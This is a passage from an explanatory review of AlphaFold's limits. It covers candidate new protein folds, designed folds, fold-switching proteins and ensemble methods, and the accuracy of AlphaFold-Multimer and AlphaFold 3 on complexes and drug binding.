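For example, Lau and colleagues' programs divided the protein with database code S0G0I7 into a TIM barrel, a very common enzyme fold, and a separate candidate of about 125 residues. DPAM treated the entire protein as one TIM barrel with an insertion. The insertion could still be a new fold by shape if no other domain has its arrangement of helices and strands, because DPAM's result shows only that the protein as a whole belongs to a known family. Pei and colleagues say that such regions may be true domains or may depend on their surroundings, and that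 deciding between these would take experiments on folding and stability.

The 432 cases with matching boundaries are therefore the clearest corrections to the Encyclopedia, while many of the others reflect a disagreement about definitions. The 4,820 unassigned domains are the best remaining candidates for new folds, but they may have relatives that have not been found. Both groups worked from AlphaFold's models, so neither could tell whether a model was correct.

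### How far the evidence goes for one candidate

The candidate that Lau and colleagues ranked first for novelty comes from an archaeon, a single-celled organism distinct from bacteria. Its strands pair up to form a closed, twisted hairpin. No other domain in the database was similar enough in sequence to join its cluster, and Lau and colleagues found no information about its function. In the full protein, it is part of a long loop that sticks out of the middle of an immunoglobulin-like domain, which has one of the most common folds. It is unclear whether the candidate is a domain in its own right or an odd extension of a familiar one, a question that Pei and colleagues also raised about many other candidates.

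The case for this fold rests on AlphaFold's prediction, since Lau and colleagues report no experimental structure for it or for any of the other 7,426. The 2023 study by Durairaj and colleagues experimentally confirmed a previously unknown toxin–antitoxin system, a pair of proteins in which one blocks the other's harmful effect. But that experiment showed what the proteins do, which is only indirect evidence about their fold.

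### Filtering by confidence

The searches depended on pLDDT, AlphaFold's estimate of its own error. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues chose the model with the highest pLDDT to represent each cluster, and they examined in detail only the 33,842 dark clusters with an average pLDDT above 90, about 5% of all dark clusters. Durairaj and colleagues included only models with an average above 95 in their preprint.

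This makes the search partly circular, because the network learned to estimate its error from PDB structures. A protein with a strange fold may get a low score because the network predicts it badly, or because nothing in the training data resembled it, even if the prediction is right. The filter discards the protein either way, so the candidates that survive tend to be those whose parts resemble known structures.

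Nobody knows how many new folds are lost this way. The 13 million proteins that matched nothing else had an average pLDDT of about 59, compared with about 72 for proteins in clusters. Many of them are probably not new folds, since AlphaFold also gives low scores to proteins with no stable shape and to those with few known relatives. Clusters found in only one species, where a recently evolved fold might be expected, had an average pLDDT of 69, only slightly below the rest, which suggests that the bias is moderate.

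Searching without a confidence filter would let in more errors. When Lau and colleagues reran the sequence of one model with very low confidence, AlphaFold's five networks returned strikingly different structures. Even a strict filter lets some errors through. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues suspect that several of their most confident models of dark proteins are wrong. A program found 1,770 pockets in these models, and 579 of them included more than 40% of the protein, but real proteins are usually too compact for that.

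The database also leaves out viruses and very long proteins, which Lau and colleagues estimate contain between 50 and 61 million domains. The true number of new folds could therefore be higher or lower than 7,427. That count includes some old folds and possibly some wrong models, and it omits any new folds that AlphaFold predicted with low confidence or did not predict at all.

### New folds that people designed

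Protein designers have made new folds and confirmed them in the laboratory, so their work provides a test with known answers. Minami, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of novel αβ-protein folds through de novo design*, studied domains in which helices pack against a single sheet. They described each fold by the order of the strands in the sheet and the direction in which each one runs. For a sheet of n strands, the number of possible patterns is:

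N = n! × 2^(n−2)

The n strands of a sheet can be ordered in n! ways, and their directions can be chosen in 2^n ways. Dividing by four removes duplicates, because turning a sheet over or upside down doesn't change its fold. Four strands give 24 × 16 / 4 = 96 patterns.

Most patterns can't easily form, for example because two connecting stretches of chain would have to pass through the same space. Minami and colleagues used natural proteins to derive three rules about which connections are favourable. Of the 96 patterns, 43 broke none of the rules, and 35 of those occur regularly in nature. The remaining eight, which the team named NF1 to NF8, were very rare or had never been seen, and the team set out to make all of them. NF8 ties the chain in a knot and had long been considered impossible.

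The team designed 60 proteins with Rosetta, produced them in bacteria and found that 28 folded properly. They determined one structure by NMR for each of the eight folds. The backbones differed from the designs by 1.4 to 2.0 ångströms.

They then gave the sequences to AlphaFold 2. None had a clear relative among known proteins, so an alignment could have added very little.

| Fold | Strand pattern in nature | Similar natural structure | All five AlphaFold 2 networks correct |
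|---|---|---|---|
| NF1 | Very rare | No | No |
| NF2 | Very rare | Yes | Yes |
| NF3 | Very rare | No | No |
| NF4 | Very rare | Yes | Yes |
| NF5 | Never seen | No | Yes |
| NF6 | Never seen | No | Yes |
| NF7 | Never seen | No | No |
| NF8 | Never seen | No | No |

In the table, too, the count depends on the definition of "new". All eight folds are new if the definition includes very rare patterns, four if the pattern must never have been seen, and six if the whole backbone must lack a natural counterpart.

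NF5 and NF6 are new by all three standards, and AlphaFold 2 predicted both from little more than a single sequence. These predictions are better evidence that it can predict an unfamiliar fold than anything in the database searches, because an experiment has confirmed them. They also agree with OpenFold's results on folds held out of training. But AlphaFold 2 was unreliable on the other four of the six folds with no natural counterpart. If proteins like those four existed in nature, a search of its predictions could easily have missed them.

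Eight proteins is a small sample, and these designs differ from natural proteins. They are simple and very stable, which may make them easier to predict. They also lack relatives, which makes them harder to predict, and Minami and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaFold 2 failed on some of them.

### Is nature's set of folds nearly complete?

The evidence points to different answers for two versions of this question: whether the PDB already contains nearly all the folds that natural proteins use, and whether natural proteins use nearly all the folds that are physically possible.

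Skolnick and colleagues' explanation of AlphaFold 2's success depends on the first claim, which the database searches mostly support. According to the Caltech thesis, predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many structures as the PDB holds, raised the number of folds in CATH from 1,349 to 2,081. That is a 54% increase, but only three or four new folds per million predictions. Koga and Tatsumi-Koga cite an earlier analysis that added 96 folds. A critic of the completeness claim can reply that there are many new folds, even though few proteins have them. Dark clusters similarly make up 31% of clusters but contain 4% of proteins. The PDB therefore covers the folds of nearly all proteins, but a much smaller share of the folds themselves.

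Minami and colleagues argue that nature has used only a small part of the possible protein folds. Their rules allow 12,348 patterns with five to eight strands that nobody has seen in nature, compared with about 400 that occur there. They regard this number as a lower limit because folds that break the rules may also be possible. The main weakness is that the team tested only four-stranded sheets, and larger sheets may be harder to fold. The rules are also imperfect, since 16 of the 53 patterns that break them occur in nature with some regularity.

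Evolution may have missed these folds by chance, since all life descends from common ancestors and tends to modify the proteins it already has. Or the missing folds may be less useful. When Minami and colleagues heated their designs, NF3 to NF6 lost their structure gradually, whereas many natural proteins lose theirs all at once. The researchers suggest this could be one reason evolution did not keep such folds.

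If the PDB contains nearly every natural fold, AlphaFold's new information is mostly about which protein has which fold. That can be very valuable to biologists, but AlphaFold could produce it by interpolating between known shapes. If many natural folds are still uncatalogued, some of the Encyclopedia's candidates could be real discoveries once confirmed. A database of natural sequences cannot contain folds that evolution never produced. Minami and colleagues found such folds because they decided to look for shapes that nature lacks. AlphaFold's loss has no term for novelty, and the system did not mark any of its 200 million predictions as a new fold. Lau, Durairaj and their colleagues decided to look for new folds, and they chose the definitions and thresholds used to pick out the candidates.

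## Proteins that move or take more than one shape

The AlphaFold database holds one structure for each protein, and the searches for new folds treated that structure as the protein's shape. But proteins move, and some switch between two quite different folds. Proteins that switch folds are a good test of interpolation, because the second shape may be missing from the training data even when the first shape and thousands of related sequences are present.

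### Ensembles, energy landscapes and disorder

A conformational ensemble is the set of shapes a protein takes, with the share of time it spends in each. Biophysicists picture it as an energy landscape, in which each point is a possible shape and its height is the free energy of that shape. A protein spends most of its time in the valleys. If it has two shapes, A and B, their free energies G determine the ratio of the times:

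p_A / p_B = exp((G_B − G_A) / RT)

At room temperature, RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). If shape A is 1.2 kcal/mol lower in energy than shape B, the ratio of time in A to time in B is e², or about 7.4, so the protein spends 88% of its time in A and 12% in B.

The difference in stability between the two shapes is small compared with a protein's overall stability. Chakravarty and Porter (2025) note in *Fold-switching proteins* that the folded state of most compact proteins is 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain. A method could estimate that stability to within a respectable 2 kcal/mol and still pick the wrong shape.

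Most protein movements leave helices and strands intact. The two halves of MCT1, a transporter in human cell membranes, tilt against each other to let a molecule through. Plasmepsin II, an enzyme of the malaria parasite, has a pocket that opens and closes. In both proteins, most residues keep the same neighbours. A fold-switching protein instead rebuilds part of its structure, for example by turning helices into strands. Experimenters have characterised about 100 fold-switching proteins, and Chakravarty and Porter cite estimates that 4 to 5% of proteins may switch folds. The change usually takes seconds or longer, and in the protein KaiB it takes hours.

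Intrinsically disordered proteins, and disordered regions of otherwise folded ones, have no deep energy minimum and shift among many shapes, so no single set of coordinates can describe them. AlphaFold 2 tends to give them low pLDDT scores, which are a helpful but not reliable warning. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts well-folded structures for some repetitive sequences that are disordered.

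### Why the loss leads to one shape

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 by comparing one prediction with one deposited structure at a time. Suppose that eight out of ten training examples for a protein and its close relatives show shape A, and the other two show shape B. Suppose also that some atom sits a distance D away in B from its place in A. If the network always puts the atom where A has it, its average error is 0.2D, and if it always chooses B, the error is 0.8D. If it puts the atom a fraction t of the way from A to B, the average is:

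0.8 × tD + 0.2 × (1 − t)D = (0.2 + 0.6t)D

The error is smallest at t = 0, which is shape A. A loss based on squared distances would have favoured a blend of the two shapes. This example leaves out most of what FAPE does, but it shows why a network trained this way should settle on the more common shape. Also reporting B would not reduce the loss.

The examples come from an archive, where the number of entries for each shape doesn't measure how long a protein spends in it. A shape that crystallises easily or interests drug companies may account for most of a protein's entries even if the protein rarely takes that shape in a cell. The archive usually has no coordinates for disordered regions.

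AlphaFold 2 can still return different shapes for one protein if a user changes the alignment, the random seed or the choice of network. Many researchers have tried to recover second shapes this way.

### Ninety-two proteins with two folds

The largest test, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024), used 92 fold-switching proteins for which experimenters had determined both folds. Both folds of every protein were in OpenFold's training data, so they were probably in AlphaFold 2's too, and about 85% of the pairs were probably in AlphaFold 3's.

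For each protein the team scored only the region that switches, because the rest of the chain would have raised the TM-score of a wrong prediction. A method succeeded if it produced at least one model of each fold with a TM-score above 0.6. Two of the methods, developed by other groups, try to get more shapes from AlphaFold 2. SPEACH_AF hides parts of the alignment by replacing selected columns with a single amino acid. AF-Cluster divides the alignment into groups of similar sequences and runs the network on each group.

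| Method | Proteins with both folds found (of 92) |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, with and without templates | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2's version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF (about 77,000 models) | 7 |
| AF-Cluster (over 200,000 models) | 18 |
| All methods combined (over 280,000 models) | 32 |

The combined result of 35% comes from a lenient test, since one good model among thousands was enough. The result is still lower than one would expect from the available information. The laboratory had used a separate statistical method to find coevolutionary signals for both folds in 56 of the proteins, and the AlphaFold 2 methods together missed 35 of those.

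Many of these proteins switch only when they bind something, so a prediction of the protein alone could reasonably miss a fold. Chakravarty and colleagues therefore gave AlphaFold 3 the binding partners where they could, for about 70% of the interactions. Even so, AlphaFold 3 found only two pairs that AlphaFold 2 had not.

Selecting models by their confidence scores made the problem worse. About 30% of all AF-Cluster's models matched neither experimental fold, compared with nearly 70% of those with the highest confidence. AF-Cluster had found the less easily predicted fold for 18 proteins, but only seven of those folds remained when the team kept just the high-confidence models, so a biologist who filtered the same way without knowing the answer would have discarded most of the correct second shapes.

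Chakravarty and colleagues also gave AlphaFold 2 both experimental structures of each of 76 proteins, without an alignment, and checked which one it scored higher. Roney and Ovchinnikov had used this procedure to argue that the network had learned an energy function. For fold-switching proteins, it scored the more stable fold higher half the time, no better than chance. The team sometimes had to infer which fold was more stable from whether a structure contained a binding partner, so some labels may be wrong, but a network that estimated energy well should still have beaten chance.

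For proteins outside the training data the result was worse. The team tried seven, with about 280,000 more models, and AlphaFold captured one. Five were distant relatives of RfaH, a bacterial protein that switches folds, and the one success was the closest of these to RfaH in sequence. AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and AF-Cluster all failed on the other two:

- Sa1 is a designed protein that changes fold with temperature. Almost 99% of the models showed one fold and none showed the other.
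- BCCIPα is a human protein whose sequence is 80% identical to that of BCCIPβ, but whose experimental structure is completely different. More than half of the models had BCCIPβ's shape, and none had the right one.

Seven is a small number, and nobody has shown that BCCIPα switches folds. It may have a single unusual structure that AlphaFold predicted incorrectly.

### RfaH, step by step

RfaH is a two-domain protein that helps bacteria copy certain genes from DNA into RNA. When it is inactive, the second domain is a pair of helices packed against the first, covering the site that binds RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying. When RfaH encounters the polymerase at a particular stretch of DNA, the second domain comes loose and refolds into a barrel of strands, which binds the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins.

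AlphaFold 2 predicts the helices from RfaH's full alignment. Chakravarty and colleagues wanted to know whether the helices came from the alignment or from the network's weights, so they followed the prediction through its stages:

1. With no recycling, the network had only the alignment to work from, and it predicted the barrel.
2. As it recycled its own output, the second domain became more and more helical.
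3. The program draws a new sample of the alignment for each cycle, so the team fed those samples to the network separately, without recycling. Every one gave the barrel.
4. They then removed the alignment and the first domain, and gave the network only the second domain's sequence. All 25 models were helical. In the laboratory, this domain on its own forms the barrel.

The alignment therefore indicated one fold, but the finished prediction showed the other, which was in the training data. The last step fits the definition of memorisation.

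This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because CFold, a network with the same design that never trained on the helical form of RfaH, also predicts helices when given only the second domain's sequence. The preference for helices may partly come from general learned patterns in which stretches of sequence tend to coil. But unlike AlphaFold 2, CFold cannot produce an accurate, confident model of the whole protein with its helices packed in the right place.

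The failure is different for lymphotactin, a human immune signalling protein that alternates between a single-chain fold and a paired fold in roughly equal proportions. AlphaFold 3 predicted a pair more than 16 ångströms from the real one, with fairly high confidence in its ordered parts. The predicted contacts were almost the same as those in the single-chain fold, but some ran between the two chains instead of within one. AlphaFold 2 predicted the correct pair from the sequence alone, without an alignment or recycling, which Chakravarty and colleagues again attribute to memorisation.

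### AF-Cluster and its critics

The case for AF-Cluster rests mainly on KaiB, a small protein in the internal clock of cyanobacteria. About 40 of its 108 residues switch between two folds. Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, found that AlphaFold 2 predicted the less stable fold for KaiB from one species. When they kept only the 50 sequences most similar to the target, it predicted the more stable fold, but with the nearest 100 it predicted the less stable one again. They concluded that different branches of the protein family carry signals for different folds, and that one signal masks the other in the full alignment.

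AF-Cluster separates the branches automatically. It found both folds of KaiB, of RfaH and of Mad2, a protein that helps control cell division. It failed on lymphotactin and two other proteins that switch between a single chain and an assembly. The team also ran the same clusters through MSA Transformer and found contacts for both KaiB folds. That network was trained only on sequences, not structures, so this is good evidence that some of the signal is in the alignments.

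Wayment-Steele and colleagues also tested their predictions in the laboratory, which few others in this dispute have done. AF-Cluster indicated that a little-studied KaiB from another strain would favour the unusual fold, and an NMR structure matched the model to within about 1.9 ångströms. They also used the clusters to choose three mutations that should reverse the balance in a third KaiB. The normal protein spent 89% of its time in one fold and 11% in the other, while the mutated protein spent 14% and 86%. By the formula above, the mutations shifted the energy difference by a little over 2 kcal/mol.

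Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) argued in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* that the clustering wasn't needed. Wayment-Steele and colleagues' own models of RfaH were accurate in 10 of 250 cases (4%) when made from clusters and in 5 of 21 (24%) when made from random samples of the alignment. Schafer and colleagues' method, CF-random, uses very small random samples and needs one or two runs per protein, while AF-Cluster needs 95 to 329. AF-Cluster also predicted a second fold for two KaiB proteins that have only one, and CF-random made the same mistake with one of them.

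The critics' other objection was that the second shapes came from the training data. In *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster*, they gave the network each KaiB sequence with no alignment, and therefore no correlations between columns. The results were on average within 2.0 ångströms of AF-Cluster's. But Wayment-Steele and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 gives the wrong fold for their laboratory-tested KaiB from the sequence alone, so the outcome apparently depends on the details of the run.

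Wayment-Steele and colleagues replied with a control in which they scrambled the columns of 12 clusters that had given good predictions. This should destroy most of the correlations, and the correct shapes appeared less often. Lee and Porter, who wrote the 2026 review, answer that the control does not address the question at issue, whether AlphaFold can predict a second shape that was not in its training data.

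Both sides can be right. Correlations in a cluster may well help AlphaFold 2 choose between two shapes it has learned, even if they are too weak to lead it to one it hasn't. The KaiB experiments fit this reading. They established which fold a new sequence prefers, which was previously unknown, but both folds were already in the archive.

### CFold, trained without the second shapes

Testing whether a network can predict unfamiliar shapes requires one that has never trained on them. Bryant and Noé present such a network, CFold, in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*. It has AlphaFold 2's design, but when a protein had two shapes in the PDB, they trained it on only one. CFold correctly predicted 57% of the shapes they held out. Most of its successes involved small or moderate movements, in which the contacts between residues hardly change, and it did poorly on large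 ones.

Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, gave CFold eight fold-switching proteins. For seven of them, one fold was in CFold's training data and the other was not. AlphaFold 2 predicts both folds of nearly all these proteins. They ran CFold in several ways and made between 1,300 and 4,300 models per protein:

- With full alignments or random samples, CFold produced only the folds it had trained on.
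- With AF-Cluster's method, it produced no accurate and confident model of either fold.
- When they kept only a branch of the protein's family tree, which leaves dozens to hundreds of related sequences, it found one missing fold, that of a KaiB.

Even that success depends on the threshold. Schafer and Porter counted a TM-score of 0.6 as correct, but there were no successes under the stricter 0.8 that Bryant and Noé had used. CFold also gave some wrong structures higher confidence than the right ones. The later review adds that CFold made 1,200 models from the 12 clusters in the scrambling experiment, and none matched either fold of RfaH or Mad2.

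One possible objection is that CFold trained on fewer structures, a little over 50,000, and so learned less about proteins in general. Schafer and Porter respond by citing OpenFold's result that 10,000 structures were nearly enough, but that result came from short training runs, so it only partly answers the objection. They accept that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these particular folds, which nobody has done because of the cost. Most of the critical studies also come from one laboratory, Lauren Porter's at the US National Institutes of Health, though Bryant and Noé are independent of it and their network also had trouble with large changes.

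These findings seem to contradict the OpenFold experiments, in which a network did quite well on folds that Ahdritz and colleagues had removed from its training data. The likely difference is in the alignments. When an ordinary protein's fold is missing from the training data, its alignment still gives clear evidence for that fold, and no close relative in the training data has a different one. For a fold-switching protein, the strongest signal in the alignment often belongs to the fold in CFold's training data, and the signal for the missing fold is weak. AlphaFold's design can predict a shape absent from its training structures when the evidence for it is strong, but tends to return a familiar structure when that evidence is weak.

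A similar pattern appears in proteins with only one known fold. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024), in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, describe pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of a human immune signal. Removing 36 residues from the precursor produces the mature form, which has a different structure. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both confidently predict the mature structure for the precursor.

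### Other ways to sample the alignment

Researchers have kept looking for better ways to choose AlphaFold's input. AFsample2, which hides parts of the alignment and switches off parts of the network at random, recovered the fold of Sa1 that Chakravarty and colleagues had missed. A related protein with that fold was probably in the training data, so AFsample2 looks like a better way to retrieve a known shape. Lee and Porter got the same fold by aligning Sa1 with that one relative. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* that repeated filtering can isolate the sequences that encode each shape. *SF-Cluster* (2026) selects sequences by "frustration," a measure of how poorly parts of a protein suit its structure.

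None of these methods gives the share of time a protein spends in each shape. AF-Cluster returns more models of whichever fold has more clusters, and the number of clusters depends on how many species biologists have sequenced. pLDDT can't provide this information either. Wayment-Steele and colleagues found that it was higher for the less stable fold of their original KaiB.

### BioEmu and models of whole ensembles

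A more direct approach is to train a network to produce the ensemble. BioEmu, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a diffusion model, meaning that it starts from random positions and removes the noise in steps, so that each run can end in a different shape. If the training works, the shapes appear about as often as they do in the real protein. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) lists three stages of training:

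1. The network trains on structures from the AlphaFold database, grouped so that it learns a variety of shapes.
2. It trains on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, simulations that compute the forces between atoms and move the atoms in tiny steps. A statistical correction adjusts how often each shape counts.
3. It adjusts to laboratory measurements of how stable many proteins are, so that the balance between folded and unfolded shapes agrees with experiment.

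People changed both the data and the fixed objective here, and the second and third stages include information about energy that AlphaFold 2's loss left out. BioEmu was tested on folding energies, hidden pockets, partial unfolding and domain movements, according to *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026). The review describes BioEmu as a substantial advance on earlier attempts, but cautions that its ensembles are learned approximations and can inherit errors from a wrong starting structure, with pro-interleukin-18 as an example.

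BioEmu did worse than a simulation in a small outside comparison. *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026) compared BioEmu's ensembles with reference simulations for ten proteins that other software had designed around a fixed fragment. BioEmu's overlap with the reference in contacts around the fragment was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for a simulation that started from the designed structure. For seven of the proteins, BioEmu's energy landscapes had an average correlation of −0.14 with the reference, compared with 0.33 for the simulation. The simulation began with a structure that BioEmu did not receive, and the reference was itself a simulation, so these results are weak evidence about BioEmu's accuracy on natural proteins.

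BioEmu also has to draw a very large number of samples before a rare shape turns up often enough to measure. *Unlocking hidden biomolecular conformational landscapes in diffusion models at inference time* (2025) describes a way to steer BioEmu that gives energy estimates sooner.

Its successor, *BioEmu2* (2026), has separate settings for the two tasks. One setting predicts the kind of structure that crystallographers and microscopists deposit, and on standard tests it is competitive with other leading models for proteins and nucleic acids. The other samples the ensemble. AlphaFold 2's training objective covers only the first task.

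### What remains unpredicted, and why

CASP added a category for multiple shapes in 2022, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*. In the 2024 round, AI models still missed important changes of shape. As of January 2026, Lee and Porter wrote, no method could reliably search a genome and pick out new fold-switching proteins. Methods also remained unreliable when a protein's second shape looks very different from its first and has no relative in the training data. Simulation had not found a new fold switch from physical principles alone, and had been used only to explore the path between two folds already known from experiments.

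The loss explains why AlphaFold 2 gives one answer at a time, and probably part of why it missed 60 of 92 proteins even though both folds were in its training data. But it can't be the main reason for the failures on unfamiliar shapes. AlphaFold 2 and CFold have the same design and were trained in much the same way, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts second folds that CFold cannot. The main difference is which structures they trained on, so the data matter most for these failures.

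The lack of physics is the deeper problem, because a network that could accurately estimate energy would not need an example of every shape. But physics is hard to add. Simulations that follow physical rules still struggle with proteins of more than about 100 residues, and when several groups simulated RfaH's second domain on its own, it took the helical form, which NMR experiments do not find. BioEmu learned from 200 milliseconds of simulation spread over many proteins, which is less time than one RfaH domain needs to switch folds once, so its training data can contain few, if any, complete simulated switches of this kind.

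None of these explanations involves the system's inability to choose its own goals. Porter's group and others noticed which questions its objective leaves out, and Lewis and colleagues wrote a new objective that covers some of them.

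## Complexes of proteins, nucleic acids and drugs

Many fold-switching proteins take their second shape only when they bind another molecule, and most proteins work in groups. A complex is a set of molecules bound to each other, such as two proteins, a protein on a strand of DNA, or a drug in the pocket of an enzyme. Predicting a complex requires finding the shape of each part and where and at what angle the parts meet. DeepMind extended AlphaFold to this task with AlphaFold-Multimer in 2021 and AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Both are less reliable on complexes than AlphaFold 2 is on single proteins, and AlphaFold 3's accuracy in predicting how drugs bind depends heavily on whether the archive already held a similar case.

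### Why interfaces are harder than single chains

Coevolution gives less help at an interface, the surface where two molecules meet, than inside a single protein. To find correlations between two different proteins, a program has to join each row of one alignment to the matching row of the other. But a species often has several relatives of each protein, and it may be unclear which relative of the first binds which relative of the second. If the program joins the wrong rows, it loses the correlation. This problem doesn't arise when a protein binds copies of itself, because a single alignment then covers both sides of the interface.

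Coevolution usually doesn't help predict how an antibody binds its target (the antigen). The immune system makes antibodies by shuffling and mutating genes during a person's lifetime, so an antibody and its antigen have no long shared history. According to *Benchmarking AlphaFold for protein complex modeling reveals accuracy determinants*, removing the alignment made no difference to AlphaFold's results on antibody–antigen complexes, and the lack of a coevolutionary signal probably explains why it did poorly on them.

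The number of copies of each chain is also often unknown. *Accurate Prediction of Protein Complex Stoichiometry by Integrating AlphaFold3 and Template Information* describes a tool that compares AlphaFold 3's ranking scores for several possible numbers of copies. The developers tried it on 28 of the assemblies that CASP released without copy numbers in 2024. For one protein with no template, the scores correctly indicated four copies. For a complex of one A chain and four B chains, AlphaFold 3 gave the wrong number and a template corrected it.

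The PDB also has few examples of some kinds of complex. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, report that some of the network's abilities peaked early in training and then declined. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns details of its few examples that don't carry over to new cases. They responded by changing how often each kind of data came up in training.

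### AlphaFold-Multimer

Soon after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, users found that it could often predict a pair of proteins if they joined the two chains with a flexible linker and entered them as one. Evans, O’Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, retrained the design on complexes instead, with these main changes:

- The program joins rows from the same species. For bacteria, it matches proteins whose genes are probably close together. For animals, plants and fungi, it ranks the candidates by similarity to each target chain and joins rows of equal rank.
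- Training examples include stretches of several chains, chosen so that many of them contain an interface.
- The 10-ångström cap on errors no longer applies between chains, so the loss falls whenever a badly misplaced partner moves closer to its true position.
- A new confidence score, ipTM, estimates how well the chains are placed relative to each other. The program ranks its models by 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM.

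Evans and colleagues scored each predicted interface from 0 to 1 with DockQ. A score below 0.23 counts as wrong and one above 0.8 as highly accurate. They tested 2,603 distinct interfaces from newer PDB entries, leaving out chains that shared more than 40% of their sequence with a template from the training data. For two different proteins, the predicted interface was at least roughly right in 67% of cases and highly accurate in 23%. For copies of the same protein, the figures were 69% and 34%. The linker trick did 25 percentage points worse on different proteins but only 5 points worse on copies, which fits the idea that joining the alignments correctly matters most for different proteins.

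Accuracy depended very little on how similar the sequences were to those in the training set. Larger assemblies were still difficult, and *Evaluation of AlphaFold-Multimer prediction on multi-chain protein complexes* puts the chance of a correct model at about 50% for six-chain complexes.

### How AlphaFold 3 builds a complex

AlphaFold 2's design was specific to proteins, since it moved rigid triangles of protein backbone and rotated amino-acid side chains. AlphaFold 3 works on individual atoms, so it can handle nearly any molecule found in the PDB:

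1. The user enters the sequences of the proteins, DNA or RNA, and describes each small molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text.
2. Four small blocks process the alignment, compared with 48 large ones in AlphaFold 2. They add what they extract to the pair representation, and the network then drops the alignment.
3. The pairformer, which replaces the Evoformer, updates the pair representation in 48 blocks, along with one row of numbers for the target itself. The pair representation now covers every pairing of a residue, a DNA or RNA unit, or a small molecule's atom.
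4. A diffusion module, which works on the same principle as BioEmu, turns random atom positions into a structure, guided by the representations from the earlier steps.
5. The program repeats this with different random seeds. In most of the published tests it made 25 structures, five from each of five seeds, and returned the one that ranked highest.

To train the diffusion module, the program takes the true positions x of the atoms and adds random noise n, scaled by a chosen amount σ:

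x_noisy = x + σn

The network has to recover x. When σ is small, it mostly has to correct bond lengths and angles, and when σ is large, it has to work out the overall arrangement of the atoms. To make a prediction, the program starts with pure noise, moves the atoms part of the way towards the network's estimate, and repeats the step with less noise each time.

This gives a different result from AlphaFold 2's loss when a protein has two shapes. In the earlier example, an atom was at A in eight of ten training examples and at B in the other two. With a lot of noise, the atom's current position gives almost no information about which place is right, so the estimate with the lowest squared error is a fifth of the way from A to B. As the noise shrinks, the atom moves closer to one of the two places and the estimate shifts to that place. A perfectly trained network would finish at A in about eight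 runs out of ten and at B in the other two.

Abramson and colleagues report that running AlphaFold 3 with different random seeds does not reproduce the mixture of shapes that a molecule takes in solution. Even a perfectly trained network would reproduce the proportions of those shapes in the Protein Data Bank rather than in a cell.

A diffusion model also tends to produce ordered structure where a protein has none. To reduce this, DeepMind added AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, because they usually show disordered regions as long, open loops.

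### Published accuracy and the limits its developers state

Researchers usually measure accuracy on small molecules by overlaying the predicted pocket on the real one and calculating the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) of the ligand, the molecule that binds to the protein. The RMSD is the square root of the average squared distance between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions. A prediction counts as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms.

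*Performance and structural coverage of the latest, in-development AlphaFold model* (2023), a DeepMind report published seven months before AlphaFold 3, gives these results for a development version:

| Partner | Measure | Comparison method | Development version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecule (PoseBusters test set) | Share correct | 52.3% (Vina) | 73.6% |
| Protein with protein | Share with DockQ above 0.23 | 68.9% (AlphaFold-Multimer) | 78.1% |
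| Protein with antibody | Share with DockQ above 0.23 | 21.2% (AlphaFold-Multimer) | 51.5% |
| Protein with RNA | Interface lDDT, out of 100 | 19.0 (RoseTTAFold2NA) | 38.0 |
| Protein with DNA | Interface lDDT, out of 100 | 28.2 (RoseTTAFold2NA) | 62.9 |
| RNA alone (2022 CASP round) | lDDT, out of 100 | 54.5 (AIchemy_RNA2, with human experts) | 48.6 |

Vina, a conventional docking program, fits a ligand into a known protein structure by estimating the forces between them, and it had the advantage of receiving the protein's true structure. The finished AlphaFold 3 did better on a cleaned-up version of PoseBusters. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives its success rate as 80.5%, or 93.2% when the user specifies the pocket. Google claims in *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* that the model is "50%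 more accurate" than the best traditional methods on this test. That figure is a relative improvement, and the gap in percentage points is much smaller.

AlphaFold 3 still did worse on RNA than the 2022 round's best group, which used human experts. It also remained weak on sugar chains attached to proteins, predicting 42.1% of chains with several sugars correctly.

Abramson and colleagues list several other limits:

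- Some molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and a drug may work in only one. AlphaFold 3 returned the wrong form in 4.4% of PoseBusters cases, even though its input specified the right one and its ranking penalised mistakes.
- Atoms sometimes overlap. In complexes of identical chains, whole chains have landed on top of each other.
- The model can still invent structure in disordered regions. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a course page from the institute that runs the AlphaFold database, explains that such regions may appear as helices. A very low pLDDT is then the main warning.
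- It may give the wrong shape for the molecules entered. Cereblon, a human protein, is open on its own and closes when it binds certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape with or without the drug.
- Proteins with few known relatives remain difficult. The accuracy of single chains depends on alignment depth about as much as it did in AlphaFold-Multimer, although the new network gives the alignment a much smaller role.

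### Antibodies and the CASP rounds

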